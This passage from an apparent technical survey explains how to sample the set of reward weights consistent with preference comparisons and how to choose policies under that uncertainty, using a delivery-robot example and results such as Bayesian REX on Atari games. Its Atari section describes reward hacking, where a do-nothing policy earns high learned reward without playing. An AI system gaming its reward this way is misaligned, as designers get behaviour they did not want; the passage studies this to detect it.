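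But comparisons spoil that simple shape. If the answers leave a thin strip along w₁ = w₂, every chord in the w₁ and w₂ directions is short, and coordinate hit-and-run never moves along the strip as a random direction occasionally would. Rounding helps here too. *Higher-Order Hit-&-Run Samplers for Linearly Constrained Densities* (2026) cites CHRR, which combines coordinate hit-and-run with rounding, and work on how best to thin its output.

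The Dikin walk adapts to thin regions without rounding. At each point, it uses the same logarithms of the slacks that define the analytic centre to compute an ellipsoid that is short towards nearby walls and long in open directions. It proposes a random point from this ellipsoid and accepts or rejects it so that the uniform distribution stays stationary. Kannan and Narayanan introduced the walk in *Random Walks on Polytopes and an Affine Interior Point Method*. Its mixing time from a central starting point depends on the number of constraints and dimensions but not on how thin the region is.

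From a warm start, the bound on the number of steps for the Dikin walk is proportional to the number of constraints times m. With 64 features, 300 comparisons and no redundant constraints, this product is about 23,000, compared with about 4,000 for hit-and-run's m². Each Dikin step also takes roughly m times as much computation because it involves a matrix calculation. The constants that multiply these figures are unknown, so the comparison is rough, but it favours hit-and-run where rounding succeeds. The Dikin walk is the better choice when the region is so thin that a first run cannot estimate its covariance.

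## Reading the samples: what a single estimate leaves out

Hit-and-run returns a list of weight vectors that is too long to interpret by reading it. To compare policies, a designer takes the dot product of each sampled w with each policy's feature totals Φ(π). With N draws and K policies, this gives an N-by-K table in which each entry is the value of one policy under one set of weights. Designers usually summarize the table by counting, averaging or sorting its entries.

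For the delivery robot, only differences in value between policies matter, so policy B can serve as a baseline with value zero. The column for policy A then contains A's value minus B's, w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃.

### How often each policy is best

The simplest summary is the share of draws under which a policy ranks first. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a family of methods for groups whose members have not stated their weights, has long used this measure. An SMAA analyst explores all possible weights and describes which ones would make each option the best. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the analysis from first place to every rank.

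*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) defines an option's rank under w as 1 plus the number of options with a higher value. The rank acceptability index bʳ(a) is the share of the weights under which option a has rank r. The pairwise winning index p(a, b) is the share under which a has a strictly higher value than b.

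For the robot these shares have exact values. A and B tie along the line w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃ = 0, which passes through the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) of the feasible region and meets the opposite side at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). That point is 60 per cent of the way from (1, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the line splits the triangle's area 60 to 40. The centroid favours A by 0.111, yet B is better under 40 per cent of the weights that fit the owner's answers. (The figure depends on the normalisation, and it is a probability only for someone who accepts the uniform distribution as a description of what is known about the owner.)

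SMAA also gives each option a central weight vector, the average of the weights that put it first. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) interprets this vector as the preferences of a typical decision maker who would choose that option. The vector is (0.70, 0.23, 0.07) for A and (0.48, 0.34, 0.18) for B. The owner could not state any weights at the start, but may well recognise which of these two typical decision makers they resemble.

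Suppose a more cautious policy C does everything B does and avoids 0.1 more units of harm. Its feature totals exceed B's by (0.1, 0, 0), so its value is higher by 0.1w₁. A beats C where 0.9w₁ exceeds w₂ + 2w₃. The boundary of this region cuts off the corner (1, 0, 0), crossing one side of the triangle 56 per cent of the way along from that corner and the other side 95 per cent of the way along. A's share is the product of these two fractions.

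| Policy | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| B | 0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| C | 46.7% | 53.3% | 0% |

B's share of first places has dropped from 40 per cent to zero, although neither B nor the owner's answers have changed. Acceptability indices depend on which other options are on the list. The pairwise index p(B, A) is still 0.4.

Such a table is also hard to turn into a single ranking. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes two methods, averaging each option's rank over the draws and ranking the options at the barycentre (another name for the centroid). The two methods disagree for the robot. C has the better average rank, 1.53 against 1.87 for A, but A ranks first at the centroid. Average rank ignores the size of each win or loss, and A's wins over C are larger on average than its losses.

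Published applications use the same procedure on a larger scale. For example, *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses hit-and-run to sample 100,000 weight vectors for each of three perspectives on how to evaluate a group of students. The resulting table gives, for every pair of students, the chance that one ranks above the other.

### The average needs only the centroid

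A risk-neutral chooser ranks policies by their average value over the feasible weights. Such a person has no use for most of the information in the samples, and the proof is short. Call the centroid w̄. The feature totals of a policy do not depend on w, so

E[w·Φ(π)] = E[w]·Φ(π) = w̄·Φ(π)

where E now averages over the feasible region. The policy with the highest average value is therefore the policy that is best at w̄.

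The same holds for someone who wants to minimise average regret. The regret of a policy under w is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for that w:

regret(π, w) = max over π′ of w·Φ(π′) − w·Φ(π)

Averaging both sides gives

E[regret(π, w)] = E[max over π′ of w·Φ(π′)] − w̄·Φ(π)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, so minimising the average regret means maximising w̄·Φ(π), which is ordinary planning with the centroid as the reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any weighting of the rewards, with w̄ as the weighted average, and for policies that have to stay within a budget. They model their derivation on a 2007 theorem by Ramachandran and Amir.

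For the robot, A leads B by 0.111 on average and C leads B by 0.061, so a risk-neutral owner deploys A. The average regrets are 0.110 for A, 0.160 for C and 0.221 for B, and they differ by the same amounts as the leads.

This seriously limits what sampling can offer. A designer who will deploy the policy with the highest average value, and will learn nothing more before then, can compute w̄ and delete the samples. Sampling is still a practical way to find w̄ in high dimensions, but it takes few samples, since about 170 independent draws are enough to tell that A's average exceeds C's. The result does not justify using the other point estimates, some of which favour B.

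The proof uses linearity at every step, so it does not cover quantities that are not linear in w, such as the share of weights that favour A or the first term in the average regret. The latter matters when the owner can learn more before choosing. An owner who could find out the true weights first would gain 0.221 over B on average, compared with 0.111 from choosing A now. The difference, 0.110, is the most that further questions could be worth. It is also A's average regret, and the centroid alone is not enough to compute it.

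### Percentiles and caution

An average doesn't show how far a policy's value can fall. Across the region, A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 0.342, three times its mean. C's lead over B has a standard deviation of 0.014.

A common way to express caution is to look at a low percentile. The 5th percentile is the value that a policy exceeds under 95 per cent of the weights, and with samples one reads it off the sorted column. For A there is a formula: the share of the region in which its lead is below some x between −2/3 and 0 is

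(x + 2/3)² / (10/9)

Setting this to 0.05 gives x = −0.43. Estimating the 40 per cent to within one percentage point takes 9,200 independent draws, and the same draws give the 5th percentile to within about 0.01.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call such a percentile the "value at risk", a term from finance, and give reasons not to optimise it. Finding the policy with the best percentile is NP-hard, meaning that the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that is slightly bad under 4 per cent of the weights from one that is catastrophic under them.

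They prefer the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst draws. For N draws X₁, …, X_N of a policy's value and a level α such as 0.95, it equals

max over σ of [σ − (1/(1 − α)) · (1/N) · Σ max(0, σ − Xᵢ)]

The formula starts with a threshold σ and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 20 when α is 0.95. The best σ is then the 5th percentile. Because the formula is piecewise linear, the designer can use a linear program to find σ and the policy together. Given the sampled rewards, the program returns the most cautious policy for the chosen α.

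| Lead over B | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| Standard deviation | 0.342 | 0.014 |
| 5th percentile | −0.43 | 0.041 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | −0.51 | 0.038 |
| Worst case | −0.67 | 0.033 |

C's average value is 0.05 lower than A's, but its lead never falls below 0.033, so a cautious owner would choose C. Brown and colleagues allow for intermediate attitudes to risk by maximising λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the conditional value at risk. A beats C only if the owner sets λ above 0.92, so even modest caution reverses the choice based on the centroid.

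Their factory machine example shows the same reversal in a problem with several steps. The machine ages through four states, and in each the operator can replace its parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Across 2,000 sampled rewards, the policy that is best on average never replaces anything. The policy that is best for the worst 1 per cent of them always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it.

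For A and C, the table gives percentiles of their lead over B. This is the right measure if B is what the robot does now and the owner wants to avoid making things worse. These percentiles can't be found by subtracting percentiles of the raw values, though the average lead can be found by subtracting the averages.

### Worst cases and regret

The most cautious rule picks the policy whose lowest value over the region is highest. Here it also picks C. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that when the set of possible rewards is a polytope, a linear program finds this policy exactly, without sampling. He also shows that this policy may have to be random. His example has one state and two actions, and the reward is 1 per step either for the first action or for the second. Any policy that always takes the same action could get no reward, while a coin toss at each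 step guarantees an average of 1/2. This is another case where a policy that can learn does better than one fixed in advance, because a robot that could observe its first reward would work out which action is rewarded and repeat it.

A known weakness of worst-case rules is that one extreme reward can determine the decision. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) raises the related concern that the worst reward in a broad set may be implausible, and restricts the set to weighted sums of interpretable features to keep it realistic. The rewards in the polytope here already have that form, but with few comparisons the polytope can still contain weights that no real owner would hold.

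Minimizing regret is a different kind of caution. A policy's largest regret is the most it could lose compared with the best policy under the true weights, and the minimax-regret policy makes this as small as possible. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the reward after seeing the policy, and calls the adversary's choice the witness. For A, the witness is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where C is better by 0.7. For C, it is (1, 0, 0), where A is better by 0.9. Minimax regret therefore selects A, which is not selected under either the percentile or the worst-case criterion.

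The two rules disagree because the worst-case rule leaves out the gains that C forgoes when harm is nearly all that matters, while regret counts them in full. The worst-case rule suits an owner who would be blamed for any deterioration, and regret suits one who would be blamed for a missed opportunity. Randomizing helps here too, since a robot that runs A on 56 per cent of its deliveries and C on the rest has a largest regret of 0.39, well below that of either policy alone.

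Regret is easy to compute for a short list of policies, because comparing a policy with each rival takes one linear program. But an environment with many states has too many possible policies to list. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising the largest regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, as *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Special structure can remove this difficulty. For a language model, each prompt can be treated as a separate choice among responses, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this separation to reduce worst-case regret to a linear program. Lazzati and Metelli add that the largest regret can be infinite for every policy if the rewards are unbounded, so the rewards must be normalised here, as they must be for sampling.

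### Ambiguity that changes behaviour

If the owner had only B and C to choose from, the feasible region would be the same triangle, and the harm weight could still be anything from 1/3 to 1. But C is better than B at every point in the triangle, so this uncertainty would not affect the choice. When A is also an option, the best policy differs between two randomly drawn weight vectors about half of the time.

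Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, make this distinction exact. They wanted a short test, like a driving test, that shows whether a robot's policy is optimal under a person's reward. Write OPT(R) for the set of all policies that are optimal under the reward R. The consistent reward set of a policy π, which Ng and Russell had already described, contains every reward that makes π optimal:

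CRS(π) = {R : π ∈ OPT(R)}

A policy's acceptability index is the share of the feasible region that lies in its consistent reward set. For A, with C available, the index is 53.3 per cent.

Belonging to this set is not enough to guarantee good behaviour. The zero reward lies in every consistent reward set, and a robot that optimises it may do anything at all. Brown and colleagues therefore define the aligned reward set of the person's reward R as

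ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

If a robot's reward comes from this set, any policy that is optimal under that reward is also optimal for the person. The main change to the condition on the weights is that ≥ becomes >. Brown and colleagues prove that w′ is aligned if, in every state, each action that is optimal for the person has a strictly higher value than each action that is not, with values computed using w′ and the person's optimal policy. The strict inequality rules out ties, which could let the robot choose an action that is not optimal for the person.

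For example, A and B tie at the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0), so if they are the only options, the corner is consistent with A. But if the owner's true weights favour A, the corner is not aligned with them, because a robot that optimises it could run B instead.

In the part of the region where A is strictly best, all weight vectors are aligned with each other, so further questions that only separate them would not improve the policy. Near the boundary with C's part, a wrong guess changes the policy but loses almost no reward. Larger losses come from weights well past the boundary, and regret measures the size of those losses.

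All of this holds only for a fixed list of policies. A project on heart allocation, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), rejects minimax regret for this reason: the set of achievable policies keeps changing, and a small regret on one set does not generally carry over to another. Its method aims instead to find each stakeholder's weights to within a distance ε, which is useful for any later set. The two goals coincide only if the available outcomes are as varied as the weights themselves. If weights and outcomes are both vectors of length 1, someone with true weights u who receives the outcome that is best for an estimate û has regret

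1 − u·û = |u − û|² / 2

so a regret of at most ε²/2 is then equivalent to an error of at most ε in the weights.

### What the samples miss

A single draw can show that a preference does not hold under all compatible weights, but sampling cannot prove that it does. Arcidiacono and colleagues call an option "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good under all compatible weights, and "possibly" preferred if it is at least as good under some. C is necessarily preferred to B, while A and B are each possibly preferred to the other. If one policy is preferred in all of 1,000 independent draws, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it is preferred in more than about 99.7 per cent of the region, but the true weights may lie in the remainder.

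A linear program settles the matter exactly. It minimises w·(Φ(π) − Φ(π′)) subject to the same constraints that define the region, and π is necessarily preferred to π′ if the minimum is zero or more. The solver also produces multipliers that prove the bound. For A and B they are 5/3 and 4/3:

w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃ = (5/3)(w₁ − w₂) + (4/3)(w₂ − w₃) − 2/3

when the weights sum to 1. The owner's two answers make both brackets non-negative, so A's lead cannot fall below −2/3, and it reaches that value when all three weights are equal.

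With three features, the samples alone come close to this bound, and the lowest lead among 9,200 draws is typically about −0.66. In higher dimensions, the samples do not come close to the bound. For example, on a simplex with 64 weights and no comparisons, a given weight exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁶³. Its largest value among 10,000 uniform draws is typically about 0.14, although 1 is feasible. Seeing it exceed one half would take on the order of 10¹⁹ draws.

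A policy might be better than its rival by 0.2 on 63 features and worse by 0.8 on the last one, say harm to bystanders. Its lead is then 0.2 minus the weight on that feature. The chance that any of the 10,000 draws gives the feature a weight above 0.2 is less than 1 per cent, so the designer would almost certainly report that the policy wins under every sampled weight vector. The linear program, however, returns a worst case of −0.8. Optimising against the samples does not avoid the problem. Grand-Clément also gives a linear program for a finite list of rewards, and by linearity its guarantee extends to all weighted averages of those rewards. But if every draw gives the feature a weight below 0.14, so does every weighted average of the draws.

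The linear program, by contrast, doesn't measure how much of the region is bad for the policy. Its bound is the same whether the policy loses on a millionth of the region or on 40 per cent of it. It makes sense to run both, since the extra programs take little computation compared with hit-and-run. When the bound is negative and no draw is, the designer can take the weight vector that gives the bound and show it to the person whose weights they are trying to learn. If it puts most of the weight on bystanders, someone who cares mostly about them will recognise it at once, even if such weights fill very little of the region.

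## Experiments that compare many sampled rewards with one

Nobody can check which policy is right for the delivery robot, because the owner's true weights are unknown. Researchers avoid this problem by taking a reward they know, such as the score of a video game, hiding it from the method, and using it to measure how well the method does. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applying their method, Bayesian REX, to five Atari games.

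### Twelve ranked plays and 64 learned features

For each game, Brown and colleagues saved a program at intervals during its training, recorded 12 plays, and ranked them by their true scores. This ranking gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 comparisons, which contain no mistakes because they come from the score itself. The learner sees the screen with the score masked.

Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the features rather than listing them by hand. The network turns four successive screen images into 64 numbers. They trained it to rank the plays and to do tasks that need no reward, such as inferring which action led from one moment to the next. They then froze the network and used the 64 numbers as φ. The reward is again w·φ, and one vector of feature totals describes each play.

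They assumed the Bradley–Terry model of noisy answers and sampled the weights with a Metropolis walk on the unit sphere, rather than with hit-and-run in a polytope. Each step adds a small random vector to the current w, rescales the result to length 1, and compares the posterior at the two points. The posterior is the distribution over weights after combining the prior with the comparisons. The walk always moves to a more probable point. It moves to a less probable one with a chance equal to that point's probability divided by the current point's, and otherwise stays where it is. The prior is uniform over the half of the sphere that gives the worst play a non-negative total.

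Each step needs only 12 dot products, so a laptop produced 100,000 draws in about five minutes. The main runs had 200,000 steps. Older Bayesian methods train a policy for every candidate reward and would have taken more than ten hours per draw.

### Training on the mean reward

Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the mean of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. They compared both with T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward network by maximum likelihood.

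| Game | Best ranked play | Mean reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

(Two tables in the paper's appendix swap the labels of the mean and the most probable reward. The appendix's detailed results for Enduro and Space Invaders agree with the figures here.)

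Each score is an average over 30 plays. The score differences between the mean reward and the most probable reward are within the noise in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders, but are more than ten standard errors in Enduro and Seaquest. But repeated plays of one trained policy don't show how much the scores would change with a second training run.

The Enduro result, 488 for the mean reward against 135 for the most probable one, is weaker evidence against single rewards than it looks. T-REX also uses a single reward, and it scored 587. When Brown and colleagues trained the features on ranking alone, the mean reward scored 473 and the most probable reward scored 479. The low score of 135 seems to be specific to one reward vector with one set of features.

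The mean reward is also a single vector. A policy that is optimal for it has the highest average value over the draws, by the argument about the centroid. So this experiment compares two point estimates, one of which is computed from samples.

### Policies that do nothing

Calculating percentiles requires the sampled rewards. To test percentiles, Brown and colleagues trained a program on the true score and saved it at four stages, from the weak policy A to the strong policy D. They also included a policy that never acts. In some games a player who does nothing survives for a very long time, so a learned reward that is slightly positive at every step will favour this policy. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

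| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 203 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 | 8,780 |
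| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 | 2,265 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,472 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy ranks first by the mean but last by the 5th percentile, and a cautious designer would want it last. In Breakout, the best policy ranks last by the 5th percentile, and the do-nothing policy scores slightly above policy A on that measure. In Seaquest, the do-nothing policy ranks first by a wide margin on both measures.

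More ranked examples corrected the errors. For Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one play by the best policy, ranked above the original 12, and one by the do-nothing policy, ranked below them. The best policy's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. For Seaquest, a single 3,000-step stretch of doing nothing was enough to lower that policy's 5th percentile to −578. But Brown and colleagues already knew which policies had been evaluated wrongly, and chose the new examples from those policies.

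In Enduro and Space Invaders, where doing nothing doesn't prolong the game, the 5th percentile and the predicted mean both rank all seven tested policies in the order of their true scores. The centroid alone would have given the same ranking.

The percentile can also overrate a policy trained on the learned reward. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 649, while one trained on the true score reached 2,135. Yet the first policy had the higher 5th percentile, 38.1 compared with 19.5.

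### What the spread measured

Twelve plays have at most 11 independent differences between their feature totals, however many comparisons one makes. The prior on the worst play adds a twelfth direction. The weights have 64 dimensions, so the rankings and this prior give no information about the weights in at least 52 directions.

This splits the value of any policy into two parts:

w·Φ(π) = w·Φ_in + w·Φ_out

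Φ_in is the part of the policy's feature totals that lies in the 12 constrained directions, and Φ_out is the part that lies in the free directions, perpendicular to them. Reversing the sign of w along all the free directions leaves its length and the probability of every answer unchanged, so w·Φ_out averages exactly zero over the posterior and adds nothing to the predicted mean. It can still add to the spread, and if Φ_out is large, most of the spread comes from the prior.

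Feature totals grow with the length of a play. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy's plays are 73 times as long as policy A's, and its gap between the mean and the 5th percentile is about 180 times as large. Much of the warning therefore came from the length of the plays, not from evidence that doing nothing is bad.

In Breakout, the best policy hit rows of bricks that no ranked play had reached. Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings could not rule out a reward given only for hitting the lower rows. The best policy's gap per step was about nine times that of the do-nothing policy, whose screens presumably resemble the start of every ranked play. A low percentile here means that a policy produces unfamiliar features, which can happen because it exploits an error in the reward or because it plays better than anyone in the data.

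The Seaquest error has a different cause, because the mean there is also far too high. Better plays presumably lasted longer, so ranking them higher also favored survival. A test in Space Invaders shows the same effect. One of the study's authors played the game in several different styles. Hiding behind a barrier without firing scored 0, while shooting only two columns of aliens scored 315. Over the full plays, the 5th percentile was 39.0 for hiding and 25.9 for shooting. Over the first 600 steps, it was 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting, which matches the order of the game scores.

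The walk may also have moved too slowly to estimate the percentiles well. In every game but Seaquest, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each of the 64 weights. On a sphere with no comparisons, successive values of any w·Φ in such a walk have a correlation of about 0.9992, even if the walk accepts every move. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 positions. At that correlation, the remaining 195,000 are equivalent to about 77 independent draws, and the 5th percentile depends on the lowest four. The comparisons change this figure, but it shows that 200,000 steps may be too few. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing among the assumptions behind their bounds.

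*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports the opposite result on Breakout. The do-nothing policy's 5th percentile was well below policy A's. The policy trained on the most probable reward had a 5th percentile of 75.7 and scored 420 in the game. Because the ranking reversed between versions of the method, the 5th percentile is hard to rely on as a safety measure.

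The results are better when the comparisons cover the whole weight space. Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX on 100 random grids with only four features. With two ranked plays, a policy trained on the mean reward fell short of the best policy by 1.8 on average. With five plays, which can have four independent differences, the shortfall was 0.42, and with twenty it was 0.006. This test did not include a single-reward method, so it doesn't show whether the samples were needed.

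### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the disagreement among their predictions is used as a measure of uncertainty. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network and uses the variation in its predictions the same way. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five T-REX networks and with 50 random dropout patterns in the last layer. Their tables show whether the 5th percentile ranks the do-nothing policy below the weak policy A, and the strong policy D above A.

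| Method | Does nothing ranked below A | D ranked above A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 3 of 5 games | 5 of 5 games |
| Ensemble | 5 of 5 games | 2 of 5 games |
| Dropout | 2 of 5 games | 5 of 5 games |

The ensemble flagged every do-nothing policy, but it also flagged good ones. It may have flagged the good ones partly because Brown and colleagues, when scaling its predictions, subtracted each network's average prediction for A. This removes the networks' disagreement about A and leaves their disagreement about D.

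Training on the ensemble or dropout reward was less dependable than training on the mean of the draws. The ensemble roughly matched the mean reward in Beam Rider (5,925) and Space Invaders (1,165), but scored only 254 in Breakout, 282 in Enduro and 0 in Seaquest. Dropout had the best result of all in Beam Rider, 7,243, but did much worse than the mean reward in the other four games, also scoring 0 in Seaquest.

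*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) trains a policy to optimize a measure of risk over the sampled rewards, whereas Bayesian REX only scores finished policies. One version measures regret relative to the demonstrator, which leads the policy to imitate the demonstrator where the reward weights are uncertain and to try to do better where they are well known.

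*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns from an expert's behaviour, and its experiments separate more of the possible explanations for its results. In random gridworlds, it checks a fast approximation of the posterior against high-quality samples. It also compares policies based on the posterior mean with risk-sensitive ones. The baselines include a point estimate and an ensemble of point estimates, which makes it possible to check whether ensembling alone brings the same benefit.

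Several rewards can also be correct when the data come from several people. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) mixes behaviour from experts with different linear rewards. With two types of expert, its sampler assigned every expert to the correct type, while a standard single-reward method necessarily merged them. The sampler's error in the weights was no lower, at 1.355 against 1.194 for the single reward, but the single reward was compared with whichever true type was nearest, which favoured it. With three types, the sampler still found the right number, but its agreement with the true grouping fell to 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

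Many systems still discard their uncertainty about the reward at the end. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who work with noisy answers, measure this uncertainty with an ensemble while they collect comparisons, but then fit and report a single weight vector w for a linear reward.

### Hit-and-run against the maximum margin

*PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) samples a polytope of the same kind as the delivery robot's. The paper uses if–then rules to explain a neural network's decision, for example that a bank customer is likely to leave. Many rules can explain the same decision, and people differ in which ones they find useful. A rule's score is a weighted sum of the features it contains, the share of records it covers (its support) and how strongly its conditions point to the decision (its confirmation). A penalty for length is subtracted. The weights are non-negative and sum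 to 1. A user ranks a few rules, each neighbouring pair in the ranking gives a linear inequality on the weights, and the program ranks the remaining rules.

The study compares three ways of using the region of weights that fit the comparisons. One takes the maximum-margin vector, another averages 10,000 hit-and-run draws to estimate the centroid, and the third returns every rule that ranks first under at least one draw. It tests them on three datasets, two on customer churn and one on home loans, with simulated users who never make mistakes.

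The centroid usually recovered both the users' weights and their full rankings slightly better than the maximum margin, but the difference was statistically significant in only some tests. The maximum margin placed more new rules above the user's favourite from the original ranking, an average of 1.7, 5.4 and 3.5 on the three datasets, against 1.3, 4.6 and 3.0 for the centroid. Greco and colleagues see this as useful exploration, but the count doesn't show whether the new rules belonged there.

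The choice of simulated users probably helped the centroid. Greco and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and then divided by the sum. With 12 weights, this makes the users' weights vary only about 60 per cent as much as they would if drawn uniformly from the simplex. The users therefore lie nearer the middle of the simplex, where a centroid is also likely to be, whereas a maximum-margin vector often sets several weights to zero.

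The third method matched the users' five favourite rules much less closely than the others, but the score puts it at a disadvantage. The score divides the number of rules that two lists share by the number that appear in either. If one rule comes first under every draw, the method returns only that rule and can score at most 1/5 against a list of five, even though the answer is certain and correct. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether the full set of draws is useful.

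An example using breast-cancer data shows why errors in the weights can be harmless. The simulated user ranked 10 of 15 rules. The maximum-margin vector gave confirmation a weight of 0.180 instead of the true 0.003, and gave support and length no weight instead of 0.114 and 0.157. It still reproduced the user's ranking exactly and identified all five favourites. Its ranking of all 15 rules differs from the true one by three swaps of neighbours, for a rank correlation of 0.94. (Greco and colleagues report 0.41, which doesn't match the two rankings they print.) Support and confirmation tend to rise together in these rules, so weight on one can substitute for weight on the other. If they didn't rise together in a new set of rules, the same vector could rank those rules badly.

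Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022), in *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting*, compared 16 ways to choose one model from a polytope. In their illustration, a simulated decision maker sorts 30 European cities into three classes by environmental performance, and each method uses the answers for nine of them. On the other 21, the maximum-margin model made five errors, the centroid of 10,000 hit-and-run draws made two, and the analytic centre made one. In their larger experiment, over many simulated problems, methods based on some kind of centre were also among the most accurate.

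The centroid put two cities, Paris and Madrid, in the wrong class. Paris belonged in the middle class, but 94 per cent of the draws put it in the top one, and 88 per cent put Madrid there. A vote among the draws would therefore have made the same two mistakes. This doesn't show that the percentages were wrong, since the true weights can lie in the smaller part of a region. Testing the percentages would require many simulated people, to check whether verdicts with 94 per cent support are right about 94 per cent of the time.

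If only the centroid matters, one can sometimes compute it without sampling. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for it when the evidence is an expert's behaviour and the set of rewards is bounded in a particular way. For an optimal expert, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to every other action there. When they reversed the effect of each movement on small grids, the resulting policy mostly repeated the expert's actions. They omitted a numerical comparison with samplers, arguing that it would be unfair because a sampler has to approximate what the formula gives exactly.

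### Mapping the region from past behaviour

The region can also come from records of what people did. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, study settings such as hospitals, where trying out a new policy is dangerous. They call a weight vector admissible if it passes two tests. A policy π trained on it must earn roughly what the recorded behaviour b earns under the same weights,

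w·Φ(b) / |1 + ε| ≤ w·Φ(π) ≤ w·Φ(b) / |1 − ε|

and the records must be sufficient to estimate the policy's value with a reasonably tight lower bound. The thresholds ε and Δ set how strict the two tests are. With exact calculations, both tests give linear constraints on w, so the admissible weights form a polytope.

Prasad and colleagues limited each problem to three features and searched a grid of weight vectors instead of sampling with hit-and-run. They trained a policy for each vector and kept the vectors that passed their thresholds. In a simulator of HIV treatment, they set the thresholds so that three vectors remained. All three put their largest weight on the count of white blood cells, as the true reward does. But none gave any weight to the burden of treatment, which has 40 per cent of the weight in the true reward, and two of them rewarded a higher viral count, which the true reward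 penalises. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, two of the three remaining vectors mainly rewarded reaching the top and the third mainly rewarded moving backwards.

The hospital data cover 6,883 intensive-care admissions of patients on ventilators. The three features penalise ventilation for more than 48 hours, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The admissible weights clustered on the penalty for abnormal vital signs, which leads to cautious policies like the clinicians'.

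In the end, Prasad and colleagues also return a single reward. They start from a designer's proposal and search for the nearest admissible vector. To check the result, they compute the effective sample size

(Σρₙ)² / Σρₙ²

where ρₙ is the chance that the new policy would produce record n, divided by the chance that the clinicians' behaviour would. It measures how many records in effect bear on the new policy.

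| Designer's proposal | Effective sample size before | Effective sample size after |
|---|---|---|
| Only long ventilation | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Only reinserting the tube | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Only abnormal vital signs | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 |

Part of the improvement arises because the search favours rewards whose policies resemble past practice. The experiment doesn't show that patients would do better, and where clinicians are too cautious, the admissible weights reflect that caution.

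Hit-and-run would be slow with this method because checking a weight vector means training a policy, whereas with comparisons it takes a few multiplications. One iteration of the method's search took about 42 seconds. A hit-and-run step has to find both ends of a chord, so even with only one such test per end, 10,000 steps would take almost ten days. With approximate training, the admissible set may also not be convex, and the guarantees for hit-and-run would then no longer apply.

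## Using the samples to choose the next comparison

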